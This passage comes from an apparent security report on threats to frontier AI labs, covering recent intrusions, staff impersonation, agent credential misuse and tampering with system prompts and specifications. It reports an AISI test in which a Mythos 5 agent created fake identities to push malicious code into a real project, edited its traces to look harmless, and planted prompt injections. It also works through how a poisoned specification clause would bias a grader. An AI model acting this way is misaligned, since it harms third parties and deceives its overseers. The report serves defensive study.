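Control of the forum gave the researchers its users' sign-in tokens. A token is a string of characters that a service issues when someone logs in, so that they don't have to enter a password on every page. Because of a separate fault in OpenAI's own single sign-on system, these tokens also worked on ChatGPT. Some belonged to OpenAI employees, so the researchers could take over several employees' accounts on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One employee's Codex account was connected to GitHub, where OpenAI keeps its code, and through that connection the researchers reached the company's main internal repository.

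People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal (report available in Mint as *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*) that this repository holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets, the methods that make its models faster and more efficient. They did not think it contained model weights. RAND argues that such secrets are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation, and it lists 44 ways to steal them. Here, one employee's connected account was enough to reach a large collection of these secrets. The researchers thought they could have reached Slack and email the same way, but they stopped testing.

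#### When it happened

The attack on OpenAI must have happened in July 2026, although *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) dates its first version to 23 June and the breakthrough to 24 June. The article says the breakthrough came on the day Anthropic released Opus 5, which was 24 July, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack* confirms. Hacktron dates the break-in to 25 July and calls the next day a Sunday, which is true of 26 July 2026 but not of 26 June. A notice on OpenAI's forum announcing that the forum was back is also dated 27 July.

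Hacktron's timeline for 25 July, in Coordinated Universal Time, shows how quickly the day went.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | The researchers gain control of the forum |
| 08:00–10:00 | They submit a report to OpenAI's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws |
| 13:30–15:30 | They enter employee accounts, reach the internal code, add this to their report and stop |
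| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed the fault on its side |

The researchers entered the employee accounts several hours after they first told OpenAI about the problem. OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after that first report, which is fast for a large company. A hostile intruder would not have reported the problem, and could have done something else in the time between reaching the forum and reaching the code.

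#### Whether the account had write access

To prove their access, the researchers told Codex to open a pull request, a proposed change that a repository's maintainers can accept or reject. It would have edited a documentation file to add the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" and links to two social-media accounts. The researchers say OpenAI did not accept it.

So the account could read from the repository and submit changes to it. It is not publicly known whether the account could also accept changes, and so alter the code that OpenAI actually uses. Mint describes the access as a way to read and suggest changes. OpenAI said its review had found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes, which doesn't show whether the account could accept changes. If OpenAI required multi-party authorisation for changes to this repository, an attacker would have had to fool another employee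 into approving a malicious edit. Otherwise, access to the account may have been enough to tamper with the code.

Even the ability to propose changes is useful to an attacker, because the proposals appear under a real employee's name. GitHub numbers proposals and problem reports in a single sequence, and the Hacktron researchers' proposal was number 1,186,742, so the repository already had more than a million of them. Reviewers who deal with that volume might not look closely at a small, plausible edit from someone they know. Hacktron's proposal did not test this, because the researchers openly stated what it was.

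#### What OpenAI and others made of it

OpenAI thanked the researchers, paid them a $6,500 bounty, narrowed what the forum's sign-in tokens could do, and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions. The Indian Express called the work an authorised test, but OpenAI disagreed in part. In a comment that Jaiswal and colleagues reproduce, the company said its bounty rules explicitly excluded testing the Discourse forum, and that the payment was for the fault in its own systems.

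Critics also disputed how much of the breach was due to AI. *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) argued that a competent security programme should have prevented the breach, which relied on a missing software update and a badly configured login system. Trent also stressed that people chose the target and found the weak point. He is right that the sign-on fault would have been just as dangerous if a human expert had broken into the forum. But Opus 4.8 could not get past the forum's memory protection and Opus 5 could, so better AI seems to have made the difference at that one barrier.

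The 72 hours also exclude the preceding few months, when Hacktron had begun studying frontier AI companies and learned enough about OpenAI's services to suspect that the forum might offer a way in. Pedhapati described the team as "just three guys with Claude and Codex subscriptions", though they had a special version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to qualified security practitioners. Criminals can apparently get this version too. The security company ThreatDown told the Wall Street Journal that illicit access to such accounts sells for as little as $800. The researchers' resources were closer to those of a lone professional, which RAND calls OC2, than to those of a criminal syndicate or a state.

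OpenAI learned of the intrusion from the intruders. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company later moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence. He said they had found and fixed "a number of serious issues" in a security audit that followed both this case and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, but he did not say what the issues were.

### Cathedral: business software at Anthropic

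The next case involved Anthropic, whose model had helped Hacktron. On 26 October 2026 the Washington Post reported that a start-up called Cathedral had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*. Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, which works on offensive and defensive cyber operations for the American government.

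Cathedral's staff first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. The agents then took under 12 hours to get in through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* adds that some of those messages discussed advanced AI models.

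Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as narrower than Cathedral's account suggests. It said Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, along with contact details and basic account records for certain customers and partners, but not source code or model weights. The agents also did not reach users' conversations with Claude, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it, informed federal officials, and said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws.

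Cathedral called the result a wake-up call for every company in America, because flaws in ordinary business software had been enough to get into one of the most advanced. A senior Trump administration official, speaking anonymously, said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, Chinese intelligence might not be far behind. TechRadar doubted that this description fit Cathedral's founders, one of whom had been the Pentagon's chief data officer. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs was less alarmed.

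The two companies also disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme. Cathedral submitted its findings through the programme, so some reports call the test authorised. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it had done, TechRadar reported, citing Gizmodo. If that is true, Anthropic had to work out the rest from its own logs, and its statement about what Cathedral did not reach depends on how complete those logs are.

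Each side has reasons to present the incident in its own way. Cathedral sells this kind of work, and investors value it at $1.4 billion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had an unresolved dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. But their accounts agree on the main facts: Cathedral failed against Anthropic's own software, succeeded against a supplier's, and read internal material it should not have seen. The 12-hour figure is less informative because it leaves out the preceding days of human work, which may have taught Cathedral something about Anthropic's network.

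Neither company has said whether the agents could change anything. This matters most for the IT systems, because IT departments often create accounts and decide what each one may do. An intruder who can only read a list of accounts learns whom to target next, but one who can edit it might give themselves access to other systems, including those that train models. Slack messages are useful to an intruder because they may reveal sensitive work. An Anthropic developer who resigned in September had already criticised the company for discussing critical development work on an ordinary workplace messaging service.

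### How the cases fit RAND's categories

All the intrusions of 2026 involved a supplier: the maker of a free software library, the host of a forum or a seller of business software. This supports RAND's decision to give supply chains their own category. However, the most dangerous part of the Hacktron case was a fault in how OpenAI's login system handled tokens from elsewhere, which belongs in the category of access control weaknesses.

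Hacktron's route ran through at least four categories. It began with a known and repairable flaw, which is the first example in *Picking AI's Brain*, Hogan Lovells' summary of RAND's list. It reached OpenAI through another company's software, used real employees' tokens, and succeeded because those tokens gave access to more than they should have. Each weakness might have looked minor to whoever was responsible for it, since a forum contains little that is secret and connecting a coding agent to a repository is ordinary work for an employee. The damage came from the way the weaknesses connected, which a lab could miss if it works through the 38 vectors one at a time.

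RAND's list also covers exposures that require no break-in. In spring 2026 a group of outsiders used Anthropic's Mythos model without permission, and Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source-code files for about three hours, according to *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* from Value the Markets, a weak source that relays other outlets' reporting. Both incidents concern confidentiality rather than tampering, because using a model or reading its supporting code does not change the model or the code.

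Public reports of physical intrusion and eavesdropping are less common. 24 Chasa reports that in October 2026 American authorities arrested a Saudi citizen on suspicion of bugging a San Francisco conference room that an OpenAI executive used. The accusation has not been proven. If it is true, someone thought listening to an AI executive's meetings was worth risking prison, and fixing software would not have prevented it.

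### Reading, writing and tampering

The cases look different when what each intruder could read is set beside what they could change.

| Case | Read access | Write access | Proven tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Employees' discussions of new technology | Not publicly known | None reported |
| Axios library, March 2026 | Signing material within reach of the malicious code; OpenAI thinks the attackers probably did not get it | Malicious code ran inside the process that signs Mac apps | OpenAI reported no evidence of any |
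| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Some login material from internal repositories, which also held signing certificates | Malware ran on two employees' devices; its power to change code is not publicly known | OpenAI reported no evidence of any |
| Hacktron, July 2026 | OpenAI's main internal repository, with "limited reads" according to OpenAI | Could propose code changes; not known whether it could accept them | None; one harmless proposal, which OpenAI did not accept |
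| Cathedral, reported October 2026 | Slack messages, meeting transcripts, staff and customer records | Not publicly known | None reported |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because of how these cases became public. Hacktron and Cathedral reported their own intrusions. Anonymous sources revealed the 2023 breach about 15 months after OpenAI told its staff. The two supply-chain attacks hit many companies at once, so security researchers were already warning possible victims. An intruder who broke into one lab, quietly altered a grader and told nobody would not be discovered in any of these ways.

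A lab may also know about an intrusion and keep it secret, as OpenAI did in 2023. If labs noticed one in five serious intrusions and published half of those, there would be ten intrusions for every published one. Nobody knows the true proportions, but the limited evidence on detection is discouraging. Collins (2026) reported in *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* that, of the companies Hacktron tested, it knew of only one, Shopify, that had noticed. Anthropic did better against Cathedral, but says it flagged only some of the activity.

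Undisclosed cases could include intrusions where someone read a great deal and is still deciding what to do with it, or changes to code or training data that are already in use. Stolen code or weights may eventually turn up elsewhere and reveal the theft. But the lab itself might not know about a change, because an edit that passed review looks like any other edit and an altered training example looks like the others.

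In the Hacktron case, such a period could have lasted most of a year. A fix for the image library had been public for about a year before the researchers exploited the flaw, and anyone could have identified the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. It is not publicly known how long OpenAI's tokens had been valid outside the forum. If both faults were present for most of that year, other intruders could have taken the same route months earlier, and a check for tampering would have to cover everything the exposed employee accounts submitted in that time.

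## Impersonation of trusted staff

An intruder who signs in as an employee can change whatever that employee may change, and the lab's systems record each change as the employee's work. A software flaw is usually less useful to an intruder, because it works only until someone patches it, and exploiting it may crash a program or set off an alert. A stolen login can open every service the employee uses until someone notices or the login expires. Colleagues may also approve an edit from the employee's account that they would question from a stranger.

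Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the danger with a hypothetical example set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal the logins of several pre-training engineers at a leading lab, study the lab's data filters, and then publish poisoned code that the filters let through. The lab trains a coding model on that code and discovers the problem about nine months after the model's release.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, which would stop an intruder from deleting the record of a change. But the log would name the engineer whose login the intruder used, so investigators might question the wrong person first. They would then have to separate the intruder's edits from the engineer's own, using evidence such as when each edit was sent and from which computer.

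Impersonation takes four main forms, and only some of the public cases involve AI labs.

| Form | Public cases | Connection with AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over an existing account or session | Hacktron, 2026; the Axios maintainer, 2026 | Hacktron entered OpenAI employees' accounts; the Axios attackers hijacked an outsider's account, and their malicious code then ran at OpenAI |
| Deceiving a colleague or help desk | Arup, 2024; XZ Utils, 2024; AISI's test agent, 2026 | Analogies: the targets were an engineering firm and free software projects |
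| Getting hired under a false identity | North Korean IT workers, about 2020 onwards | Analogies: one victim was a defence contractor that develops AI equipment |
| Misusing an AI agent's credentials | Hacktron, 2026 | The agent belonged to an OpenAI employee's account |

### Taking over an account or session

The Hacktron researchers entered OpenAI employees' accounts with sign-in tokens from a forum, without needing a password. In March 2026, OpenAI's app-signing process ran a malicious version of Axios, a free library. The attackers behind that version had taken over an account by deceiving its owner.

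*The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post in which Jason Saayman, who maintains Axios, describes how attackers deceived him. They posed as the founder of a real company and had copied the founder's likeness, although Saayman did not explain how. They invited him to a convincing Slack workspace, then to a video meeting with what seemed to be a group of people. During the meeting he installed what he took for a missing update, which gave the attackers control of his computer. They then used his credentials to publish malicious versions of Axios. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the operation to a North Korean group, UNC1069.

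According to Datadog Security Labs, Saayman's account had two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Another contributor alerted npm, the service that distributes the library, and npm withdrew the malicious versions within about three hours. Saayman confirmed the compromise about four hours after the release.

In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration in its signing process, which did not pin one component to a fixed version and set no minimum age for new packages. npm withdrew the malicious version so quickly that a one-day wait would probably have kept it out. A waiting period helps even when the impersonation succeeds, provided that somebody else notices in time. OpenAI later said it had sped up the rollout of waiting periods and strengthened the protection of credentials in the systems that build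 its software.

The usual defence against stolen logins is a phishing-resistant hardware key, a small device that an employee plugs in or taps when signing in. The key responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything that works on the real one. Codes sent by text message lack this protection, because an employee can be tricked into typing one into a fake page.

However, the key protects only the login. It does not stop an attacker who steals a token afterwards or controls a computer where the employee is already signed in. A lab can add device checks, which accept connections only from computers it manages. These can block a stolen token on an attacker's own machine if the service repeats the check after login. But malware on the employee's work laptop would pass the check, because the lab manages that laptop. The lab could require a fresh tap of the key for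 every change to training code, although an infected computer might display one change and submit another.

### Deceiving a colleague or help desk

An intruder doesn't need an employee's login if someone with access will make the change for them. Help desks are an obvious target because they restore access for staff who have lost it. If a caller convinces the help desk that he is an engineer with a broken hardware key, the desk may register a new one for him. The security of the lab's login system would then depend on how well the help desk verifies callers' identities. None of the lab intrusions described above is known to have started this way.

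The best-known case of this kind happened at Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024, the press reported that one of its finance workers had paid out about $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites the case as an example of criminals using cloned voices. An attacker could similarly pose as a lab's research director and ask an engineer to change a grader. A company will eventually notice that $25 million is missing, but the engineer might never learn that the request was fake.

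#### Whether people can recognise a clone

Müller and Choong used an online game to test how well people recognise AI-generated speech. The 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements about short recordings. They correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, slightly below the 72.9% in a similar study from 2021. Their accuracy on real voices was 64.1%, down from 72.7% in the earlier study. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to spot, at 61.3%. Accuracy rose slightly with practice, from 67% in a player's first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15.

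These error rates would make human judgement a poor security check. Suppose staff receive 1,000 calls from people who say they are executives, and ten are fake. At the rates in the study, staff would catch about seven of the fakes but also distrust about 355 genuine calls. Players in the game were listening for fakes, and about half of the clips were fake. In an ordinary working day, people would probably accept more genuine calls and miss more fakes.

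A lab's staff would more often have to judge the voice of someone they know. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* reports experiments in which listeners heard two voices and judged whether they belonged to the same person, without being told that some might be artificial. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). When asked directly whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time.

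People may not be much better at detecting a clone of a voice they know. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. But it also reports that many studies find accuracy between 60% and 80%, so accuracy depends heavily on the voices, the software and the task.

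In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), participants heard scripts like those of telephone scams and told AI voices from human ones with 37.5% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. The study had only 22 participants and used generic AI voices, so it is weak evidence about impersonation of a particular colleague. Some artificial faces seem more human than real ones. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that cloned voices had not reached that point, but an impersonator only needs a clone that passes as real.

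Evidence on video is less directly relevant, because people's accuracy at detecting deepfakes in recordings may not carry over to a live video call, where an employee can ask questions but also feels pressure to be polite and answer quickly. Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies, with 86,155 participants, that found 55.5% accuracy across all media and 62% for audio.

Software detects fake voices better than people do, at least in tests. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, though they warn that such detectors often fail on fakes from systems the detectors were not trained on. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice-generation software.

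#### Calling back

To check a request, an employee can end the conversation and call back the supposed requester through a separate channel, such as a phone number from the staff directory. This works even if the employee cannot detect the clone, as long as the employee chooses the channel. The Axios attackers controlled both the Slack workspace and the meeting, so neither could be used to verify the other.

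The check fails if the intruder has also taken over the requester's phone or chat account. It also depends on staff being willing to make a senior person wait, and on the company supporting them when they do. Because it only confirms who is asking, it doesn't protect against a real executive who orders an improper change.

#### Invented colleagues

Impersonators can also invent a person and build trust in the name. The standard example is the attack on XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, while other accounts, probably part of the same operation, urged the overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 put a backdoor into two releases. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March while investigating why logins had become slightly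 slower. Most systems had not yet installed either release.

In July 2026 an AI agent tried something similar within four days. AISI was testing seven models on two simulated networks and had given the agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

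In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real free software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. One fake identity posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

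The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed the agent's unusual network traffic and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The incident shows that a model can, without being instructed to, invent several people to support one another, but given the test conditions, labs cannot use it to estimate how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

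An attacker could defeat multi-party authorisation by creating accounts for fake reviewers wherever anyone can open an account. But a lab issues accounts only to its own staff and contractors, so an intruder would have to take over a second account, deceive a real colleague, or get someone hired.

### Getting hired under a false identity

North Korean IT workers have repeatedly obtained remote jobs under other people's names. In April 2026, the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* announced prison sentences of 108 and 92 months for two Americans who had helped them. The scheme used the stolen identities of at least 80 people to get work at more than 100 American companies, and earned more than $5 million for North Korea. The companies spent at least $3 million on legal fees, repairs and other costs.

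One of the victims was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, someone overseas used the company's laptop to take technical files, some covered by American arms-export rules. The contractor is not a frontier lab, and the announcement describes theft rather than tampering.

Most false hires seem to want wages. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reports that the security company Huntress found that many do their jobs, which makes them hard to detect. However, some turn on their employers. The Straits Times' *North Korean IT contractor found remote work in New Zealand* reports that a worker at a large New Zealand company threatened to release sensitive information after the company discovered his identity and refused to pay him. ITPro's *Fake IT worker schemes are ramping up* describes a new hire at the security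 company KnowBe4 who tried to load malware onto his work computer.

These workers' aims differ from those of someone trying to tamper with a model, but their cases show labs how often false identities pass hiring checks. One group of 22 operatives received 76 job offers, according to TechRadar. Investigators found the group after one of its members applied to the security company Nisos for a remote job as an AI architect. AI also makes it easier to apply. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that had used its models to prepare suspected fraudulent job applications, although it could not determine where the users were.

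Device and location checks do little against these schemes, because the workers use genuine company laptops. American helpers receive the laptops at home and install software that lets someone abroad operate them. In a case the Justice Department announced in May 2026, a worker in China seemed to his employers to be at a house in Nashville. That autumn, American authorities searched over 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas while investigating a scheme that had reached more than 70 companies. They seized about 187 devices, including laptops, according to The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026).

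New Zealand's cyber security agency advises companies to interview contractors face to face. An in-person interview would stop an applicant who cannot enter the country or relies on an altered video image. The FBI recommends stronger identity checks, closer control of devices and better vetting of remote workers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

The person a lab interviews may not be the one who does the job. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026), by an independent researcher who gained the trust of one group, describes a recruit with no technical skills whose job was to attend interviews and meetings in English while others did the work. In a New Zealand case, the worker had recruited a local citizen to receive and operate the company's laptop. A lab would have to keep checking that the person it interviewed is the one doing the job, for instance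 by handing over the laptop and hardware key in person and holding some technical discussions face to face.

A lab also relies on its suppliers to vet the workers they provide. One of the men sentenced in May 2026 ran a company that supplied American businesses with "certified" IT workers who he knew were abroad and using false identities. A supplier like that could place an impostor among the contractors who write training examples, and the lab might never interview that person. Identity checks also don't catch an employee who uses their real name but secretly works for someone else.

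Instead of getting hired, an attacker may be able to compromise the computer of a real applicant. North Korean operatives built a fake job site aimed at applicants to American AI and cryptocurrency companies, according to CNN's *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms* (2025). Validin, the security firm that discovered the site, said the operatives wanted long-term access to applicants' computers before the applicants joined a company, KION reports. An honest new employee who signed in to a lab's systems from a compromised personal computer could then give an intruder access. A device check would help by refusing any computer that the lab does not manage.

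### Misusing an AI agent's credentials

Employees increasingly let AI agents act for them, and an agent needs credentials to read code, propose changes or start training jobs. If it uses the employee's credentials, the logs may not show which of them took an action. Someone who controls the agent can then impersonate the employee without learning a password, as Hacktron's researchers did through an OpenAI employee's Codex account.

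An outsider may also be able to influence an agent without breaking into any account. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in a web page, file or message, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. AISI's test agent tried to plant such instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them, and to persuade developers' coding tools to run its malicious code. AISI reported that the agent's most serious attempts failed, so they are not a confirmed case of stolen authority. In the same incident, one agent left behind accounts and instructions for using them, and later agents found and used both.

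Labs can limit the damage by giving each agent its own short-lived, narrow credentials. An agent repairing a data-loading program might get permission to propose changes to that program for an hour, but not to approve them or open other files. Credentials stolen the next day would be useless. Labs could also record which agent made each change and which employee started that agent, which would make suspicious changes easier to trace.

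Narrow permissions are hard to apply when a company keeps much of its code in one place, as OpenAI apparently does. Limiting Codex to a single repository would not have helped much if that repository held many of the company's algorithmic secrets, so the limits would have to apply to individual folders or files. Some agents also need powerful permissions to do their jobs. An agent that improves a grader must be able to edit it, and a successful prompt injection could make the agent submit a harmful edit within the permitted hour. The credentials would be valid and the log accurate, so the lab would have to examine the edit itself to catch the problem.

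## Unauthorised changes to model specifications and system prompts

Labs steer their models with documents in ordinary English as well as with code, and an intruder in an employee's account may be able to edit one of these documents. The effect depends on which document they edit. People often confuse three of them: the model specification that a lab publishes, the working copy that it uses in training, and the system prompt that its software places before every conversation.

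### How each text affects behaviour

Labs publish their model specifications for people to read. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", because it sets out the behaviour OpenAI wants but not every detail of how OpenAI produces it. OpenAI usually aims to keep the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour.

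An intruder who edits only the public page therefore changes no model, though the edit could help to hide tampering elsewhere. OpenAI wants the Spec to help people tell bugs from features, so a false clause could make a tampered model appear to behave as intended. The deception would probably not last long, because OpenAI released the text into the public domain and put its source on GitHub, where anyone can keep a copy (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*).

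The working copy of a model specification is the text that staff, graders and data-writing models use during training. Its wording may match the public page, but the training software reads a file inside the lab. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*. Claude models use it to write synthetic conversations and suitable responses, and to rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train later models on this data. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names Claude as its primary audience. OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for humans, but it also trains models on written rules. In a technique called deliberative alignment, its models learn to reason through safety specifications before they answer.

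If someone alters the working copy, restoring it after training does not repair the resulting model, because the effect is already in its weights.

In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to output a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used the document in training. Anthropic published the full constitution about two months after it released the model, and until then the public had no official copy to compare with the model's behaviour.

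The system prompt is much shorter than the constitution, which runs to over 35,000 tokens. Willison puts that at more than ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt. The model processes the prompt afresh in each conversation, so a new sentence takes effect without any training. For example, Willison quotes a published paragraph that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 5's prompt to tell the model that the company had suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026, to comply with American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5 could not have learned this in training, because its training data ended earlier. A false paragraph added by an intruder would reach users just as quickly.

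Training limits what a system prompt can do. OpenAI teaches its models a "chain of command", a ranking of instructions by source, in which some safety rules override anything a user or developer asks for. If an intruder edited OpenAI's own system prompt, their instructions would rank near the top. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity, but that promise would not stop an intruder from doing so.

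| Text | Who or what uses it | What an unauthorised edit does | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published specification | Users, researchers, policymakers and staff | Misleads readers about what the lab intends | When the lab corrects the page |
| Working copy | Graders, data-writing models and training staff | Changes the examples and scores that shape the next model | When later training overrides it |
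| System prompt | Every running copy of the model that receives it | Changes answers from the next conversation | When the lab restores the old prompt |

Labs also have more detailed documents that fewer people read. Anthropic may give Claude supplementary guidelines on topics like medical advice and cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the public version may not include every detail. An intruder might prefer to alter one of these documents, because a change to the constitution would attract more attention.

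### How an altered clause changes the next model

Suppose a lab's specification tells the model to recommend the product that best fits the user's needs. An intruder adds "and treat Alder as the best fit whenever several products would do" to the working copy. Alder is a hypothetical maker of accounting software. The lab's grader, a model that reads the specification, now gives 0.2 points more to an answer recommending Alder than to an equally good answer recommending a rival, although nobody has changed the grader's code.

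Reinforcement learning commonly tries to maximise

average score − β × distance from the old model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the old model's. The penalty discourages the model from giving up what it learned earlier in pursuit of high scores, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution to this problem has an exact form:

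new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Here r is the answer's score, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 100%. With a bonus of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, the odds of an Alder answer are multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the old model recommended Alder 10% of the time, Alder's share before dividing by Z is 0.10 × 7.4 = 0.74, while the other answers' share stays at 0.90. Alder's new share is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.90), or about 45%.

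| Bonus for recommending Alder | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers recommending Alder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.4 | 55 | 86% |

A careful attacker might choose the smallest bonus. A lab that compared 100 answers from the old model with 100 from the new one would notice if the share recommending Alder jumped from 10% to 45%. It could easily mistake a rise from 10% to 12% for chance, even with 1,000 answers from each model. But over a million such questions, that smaller rise would mean 20,000 extra recommendations for Alder.

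The calculation assumes that answers score equally apart from the bonus, that the grader applies the bonus every time, and that training continues until it reaches the best solution. Real training usually stops before then, and labs can limit changes in ways other than this penalty. Later training may weaken the preference, or the model may learn something broader, such as favouring well-known brands. The 45% therefore illustrates the mechanism but can't predict what would happen at a real lab.

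OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case that happened by accident, in which the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward signal meant to encourage it also favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

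The habit spread beyond that personality. As creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many of them in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, and describes how a model's answers can carry such a habit into later training. The effect of a bonus for Alder in one product might spread in the same way.

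OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when use of "goblin" had risen 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. It did not find the cause until after GPT-5.5 had started training, and it retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. When staff saw the same pattern in GPT-5.5, they added an instruction to Codex's prompt to avoid talking about goblins. Willison quotes the instruction, which also covers raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A prompt can immediately suppress behaviour that would take another round of training to remove.

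OpenAI did not at first consider the goblins alarming, so an urgent investigation would probably take less time. But users could see and joke about goblins, whereas few people would remark on an ordinary recommendation for accounting software. Staff might also suspect a training flaw before tampering. OpenAI lists several innocent reasons why its models depart from the Spec, such as training that lags behind the text or generalises in unintended ways.

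### xAI's two unauthorised prompt changes

The best public evidence about altered system prompts comes from xAI, which admitted two unauthorised changes to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok in 2025. It blamed the first on an employee and never identified who made the second. It attributed neither to hackers.

In February 2025, users on X noticed that Grok's system prompt instructed it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns xAI, the company that makes Grok. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, and had not asked anyone for confirmation. So one person acting alone could apparently change how Grok answered the public.

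Users spotted this instruction because xAI let them read the prompt. Babuschkin said the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, that Musk had not been involved, and that the system was "working as it should". Openness did help xAI fix the problem quickly, but users could find it only after the change had gone live, and no one at xAI seems to have caught it first.

The second, cruder change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat reported that Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about why business software is hard to replace. This time users noticed the bot's answers rather than the wording of its prompt.

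xAI said the next day that the change violated its policies and that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompts. Its promise to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review" implies that at least some of them still could. xAI did not explain how the review had failed. Grok told users that a rogue employee was responsible, but a chatbot has no special knowledge of who used which account at its developer.

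A hacker with the right employee's login could have made either change, and might have written a less noticeable instruction. One that applied only to questions about a particular company or election would have produced far fewer strange replies for people to share.

#### Whether xAI kept its promises

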